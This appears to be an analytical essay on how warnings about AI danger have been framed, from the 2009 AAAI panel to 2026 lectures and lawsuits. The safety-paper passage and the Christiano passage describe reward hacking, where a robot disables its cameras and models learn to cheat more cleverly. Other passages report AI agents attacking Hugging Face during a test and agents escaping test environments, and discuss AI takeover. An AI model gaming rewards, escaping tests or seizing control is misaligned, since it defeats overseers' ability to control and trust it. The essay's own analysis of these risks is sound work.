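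Leading AI researchers first tried to reassure people. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had debated gene splicing in 1975. According to the interim report by its chairs, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panel doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, or that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers.

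The panel thought that novels and films fuelled the public's fears. It suggested telling people how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, then directing attention to problems researchers could already work on, such as privacy and malicious software that learns about its victims. This approach is close to the deficit model. Horvitz and Selman also explained why they did not share the biologists' urgency. Gene splicing had advanced suddenly, whereas AI researchers were openly disappointed with their own progress.

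The panel led to a longer project, which Horvitz (2014) introduced in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. Selman, the panel's other chair, recalled in slides for a talk called *Intelligence Explosion* that warnings in 2009 had come from outside the field and had seemed too alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently five years later, mainly because machine perception had started to work. His account supports the view that new AI abilities change researchers' minds more than changes in how warnings are worded.

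### The danger as a research programme

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on 11 January. The letter mentions the possible end of disease and poverty but describes the danger only as "potential pitfalls". It mainly addresses researchers and recommends work on making AI systems "do what we want them to do", with examples in an attached document.

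Over 11,000 people signed the letter, including both chairs of the 2009 panel, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that AI may kill everyone, signed the same text as LeCun, who has since dismissed that fear. They could all sign because the letter didn't commit them to a view of how bad things might get. The signatures show wide agreement that the research was worth doing, but very little about how dangerous the signatories thought AI was.

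Elon Musk soon pledged $10 million, saying he did so because leading researchers had called AI safety important. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, nearly 300 teams applied and 37 were chosen. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the final sum as $6.5 million. Thomas Dietterich, who later criticised the AI Impacts survey, received a grant to study how an AI system could act carefully in situations its designers had not foreseen. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes the call for proposals as an important step for a new field.

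The letter's mild wording probably made it easier to sign, but nobody can show that the wording led to the research. Musk was already worried about AI. The institute had just held a conference in Puerto Rico, where it could win people over in person. Researchers also apply for grants whatever the tone of the announcement.

The Future of Life Institute could not control how others framed its work. A 2015 news report reproduced by the Oxford Martin School was headlined *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, although in the same report the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that the *Terminator* films distracted people from the real issues.

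The fullest challenge framing came a year later in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), whose six authors included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. They wrote for machine learning researchers and defined the danger as accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They argued that nobody needs extreme scenarios about superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that such scenarios can lead to speculation that lacks precision. They then set out five problems, using the example of a robot that cleans an office:

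- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** engineers reward the robot when it sees no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot cannot ask about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from occasional checks.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try new ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop into a socket.
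- **Distributional shift:** habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents the fear that a robot will cause harmful side effects as a research problem. Engineers could penalise the robot for every difference between the room now and the room at the start, but it would then try to stop people from moving things. They could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. That fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. Researchers can test ways to fix these specific failures, whereas Wiener offered no such list of experiments in 1960.

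Some of these terms are now common in discussions of AI, though most of the experts in Field's survey were still unfamiliar with scalable oversight.

### Asking companies and governments to stop

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter very different from its earlier one. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists several dangers, from propaganda and the loss of jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. It also says that not even the creators of the newest systems can understand, predict or reliably control them. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if they refused.

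The letter mainly presents AI as a risk, but it also proposes work for the pause. Laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and developers would make existing systems more accurate and easier to interpret. It ends with the prospect of "a long AI summer".

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 31,810. Selman, who had helped reassure the public in 2009, signed it, as did Musk. The leading laboratories did not pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

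On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not explain how AI could cause extinction, or who should do what about it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, although none of them appears among the prominent signatories of the pause letter. A company gives up much less by signing a statement with no specific demands than by pausing its work. According to the preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

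It got attention, and in November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already put AI on governments' agendas, so nobody can say how much the two texts from that year contributed.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call on governments to agree on a worldwide halt. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had worked for years on the technical problem of keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values, and one of its researchers received a grant to study it in 2015. They turned to demanding a halt because they no longer expect anyone to solve the problem in time. The book became a bestseller, but AI companies kept building more capable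 models.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence followed that autumn and has gathered 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Even this ban would leave researchers with work to do, since only they could bring about that consensus.

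### A warning in Toronto and a lawsuit in San Francisco

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces them with an introduction by the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Christiano began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the American military.

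Christiano said that any number he gave would be a subjective opinion. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers took the fastest and easiest route, but hoped the actual chance was much lower because they would not take it. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

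Much of his evidence concerned reward hacking, one of the five problems in the 2016 paper. He argued that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to do well in a test, much like the robot that switches off its cameras. The 2016 paper described the same mechanism, but he now had real cases and drew a far more alarming conclusion from them. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also called AI's sudden advance in mathematics in October a "warning shot".

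Christiano's proposals included more openness from companies, shared safety standards, international coordination and probably an immediate slowdown. He also runs the Alignment Research Center, which is looking for a theoretical alternative in case present alignment methods fail. In an October interview with BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he put its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

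On 12 November four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that AI could destroy humanity. Amodei, for example, had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four, and Musk had spoken of "civilization destruction". The plaintiffs argue that the companies are violating Californian law against unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance.

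Florida had already asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. That pause is closer to what the 2023 signatories wanted than anything the laboratories did at the time. The lawsuit, the July attack and OpenAI's own test results could each explain the pause.

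### Does a challenge framing hide the danger?

Supporters of the challenge framing say it makes the work respectable. A young researcher can get a grant, a publication and a job by studying side effects, and can explain the subject to a sceptical colleague without mentioning extinction. Hobbhahn's advice to begin with a technical problem rests on the same idea. People who disagree about the size of the danger can also work together, as the 2015 signatures suggest.

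Critics object that this framing hides the stakes. Someone who read only the 2015 letter would not learn that several signatories thought humanity might not survive. The omission matters because the right precautions depend on the worst case. A company whose robot might at worst break a vase can sell it and repair faults as customers report them, but if the first serious failure could end humanity, the company has to find the faults before it switches the system on.

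Amodei and colleagues have a good answer to the charge of concealment. They refer readers to the literature on superintelligence, explain why they set it aside, and say that accidents will matter more as AI takes on more important work. Solving reward hacking for a cleaning robot might also help to solve it for a far more powerful system. But this answers only part of the criticism, because the 2016 paper gives readers several reasons to start an experiment and hardly any to slow down.

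Another accusation is that people will build the machine to solve the problem it poses. Joy recalls that fear of a German bomb brought physicists to Los Alamos, and that they carried on after Germany surrendered. He quotes one of their younger colleagues, Freeman Dyson, who called the glitter of nuclear weapons "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist". In 2015 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compared AI to a rocket whose builders first maximise acceleration and then also have to think about steering, which assumes that the rocket will be launched.

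The best example of safety work helping to speed up the AI race comes from the career of Christiano, who now wants to slow that race. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and developers train it to produce the kind that people prefer. The method was an attempt to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Hinton said in October 2026 that it had given OpenAI a huge advantage over Google.

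Defenders can reply that powerful systems nobody could steer would have been worse, and that companies would have found another way to make chatbots useful, but these are guesses about what would have happened. Their stronger argument is that some faults appear only in capable systems, so researchers need such systems to study. However, this supports examining existing models more than it supports training larger ones.

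### Does a risk framing cost credibility?

The main argument for presenting AI as a risk is honesty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. If AI might kill people, they have a right to be told whether or not they can help prevent it, just as a patient has a right to a diagnosis. Supporters add that nobody accepts burdensome limits on a technology to solve an interesting puzzle. In Roniger's experiment, the fearful article raised support for a pause the most, which is some evidence for their view.

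One objection is that such warnings sound like salesmanship or fantasy. In 2009 most of the AAAI panel thought they were exaggerated. The Los Angeles Times, in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), raised the possibility that the statement was a marketing ploy, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Infobae reports that the website Gizmodo similarly said of Christiano's lectures that urgency helps safety organisations raise money, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation.

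The marketing theory may explain why some executives signed, but it does not explain why many others did. Hinton had just left Google, and the professors of philosophy and epidemiology had no AI products to sell. The 2026 lawsuit is also a problem for the theory, because the plaintiffs now use the executives' warnings against them. As a result, lawyers may advise company leaders to say less, which would deprive the public of some of its best evidence of what those leaders believe.

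A second worry about credibility, and one that is harder to answer, is that Christiano has named a period of three years. If no disaster happens by the end of 2029, many people will conclude that he was wrong, even though a 15% risk means an 85% chance of no disaster. Defenders of the risk framing can only reply that if he had kept quiet and the disaster had come, the loss would have been far greater than a loss of credibility.

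Critics also fear that alarm makes people give up. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, and Yudkowsky and Soares mean it as a reason to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. But a reader who thinks somebody is bound to build it will hear only "everyone dies." In Witte's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a response that would work but that few readers can carry out alone. Wiblin handles this better in his introduction to Christiano's lectures because he gives every listener something to do. He asks those with useful skills to look for a full-time job on the problem, and everyone else to speak about it loudly and in public.

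The last criticism of risk framing is that it makes enemies. The pause letter objects to "unelected tech leaders", and the plaintiffs in San Francisco speak of an "unlawful path to disaster". Engineers who are told that they are endangering everyone may stop listening, although they would have to change the machines. Joy's essay contains an extreme case. The passage about dependence on machines that first disturbed him was by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy condemned the murders but thought the argument had some merit. One murderer does not discredit an argument, and campaigning through letters and courts is an alternative to violence. Still, a writer who says that a few named people may kill everyone has good reason to tell readers clearly not to use violence.

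A government that believes AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons may decide to negotiate with other countries, or it may treat them as enemies and try to develop it first. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks pointed to international cooperation against nuclear war as a model. Joy drew a darker lesson from the same history, in which the 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control failed and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later.

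### Present harms

A third group thinks both framings neglect people AI is already harming. In 2023, TechTarget reported the view that society should deal with existing bias before the risk of extinction. The pause letter made the disagreement public, because its first reference is a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, several of whom publicly rejected the letter. They argued that the harms come from what companies do now, such as exploiting workers and copying people's data, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from those responsible.

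Those who warn about extinction reply that people can worry about both. The 2023 press release says that the harms people already suffer need attention, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction distract readers, though they did not study editors or governments. The critics' best argument is the practical one that a person denied a loan by a biased system can name the company, show the damage and go to court, and that a rule forcing the company to explain its system might also help against later dangers.

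Critics of this third view answer that present harms are a poor guide to unprecedented ones. For example, a law against biased lending would do little about AI agents that escape a test environment.

By 2026 the camps had moved closer together in practice. The consumer and online safety groups that brought the November lawsuit rely on both past attacks and the threat to humanity's existence. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is mainly about machines replacing people at work and power concentrating in unaccountable institutions.

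### When a framing becomes misleading

Every short text leaves something out, so an omission alone does not make a framing dishonest. A reasonable test is whether readers would decide differently, and feel deceived, if they learned what the writer knew but left out. An engineer who joins a project on AI side effects loses nothing if one of its founders also fears human extinction. But a minister who approves a new laboratory because researchers seem to have the risks under control could reasonably complain if those researchers privately expected a catastrophe.

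The 2016 paper does fairly well by this test, since it states which framing it uses and why. The 2015 letter is more doubtful. Some signatories had written openly about extinction elsewhere, so this was hardly a secret, but few readers would have looked it up. The 2009 panel does worst. It advised scientists to tell the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, while some of its members wanted research to define the idea better and find out how likely it was. The panellists may sincerely have felt comfortable, but they offered the public more certainty than they had.

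Small changes of wording can make a risk framing misleading. Signatories of the May 2023 statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside nuclear war, but the press release's headline described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about its size that they had not made. Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies only if developers take the fastest and easiest route. Wiblin first describes it as the risk without "significant additional precautions", but a few lines later speaks of driving the risk "down from 50%", as though that were the present figure.

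Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so AI would overtake it only if a listener's chance of dying because of AI exceeded 20%. At that level, cancer would cause a quarter of the remaining 80% of deaths, which is also 20%. In September he estimated a 15% chance of a loss of control over three years, which is too low even if a loss of control killed everyone. His remark could still be true if he has since raised his estimate or expects much of the danger to come later, but a listener could not have known that it depended on this.

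Writers often use different framings for different audiences, such as a technical one for students and an alarming one for politicians. This is honest if each audience could read the other's text without feeling tricked, but it becomes manipulation if the writer relies on them not comparing the two.

Presenting a danger as a challenge suggests that it can be solved, so anyone who does this should also say how much risk remains. Saying that researchers are working on a danger can sound as if they have nearly removed it. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and that one project has a 10% chance of preventing it entirely. The project lowers the risk only to 18%, which may be an excellent reason to join it but doesn't justify anyone else relaxing. Christiano gave reporters the odds when he described the problem, but the 2015 letter and the 2016 paper didn't include them.
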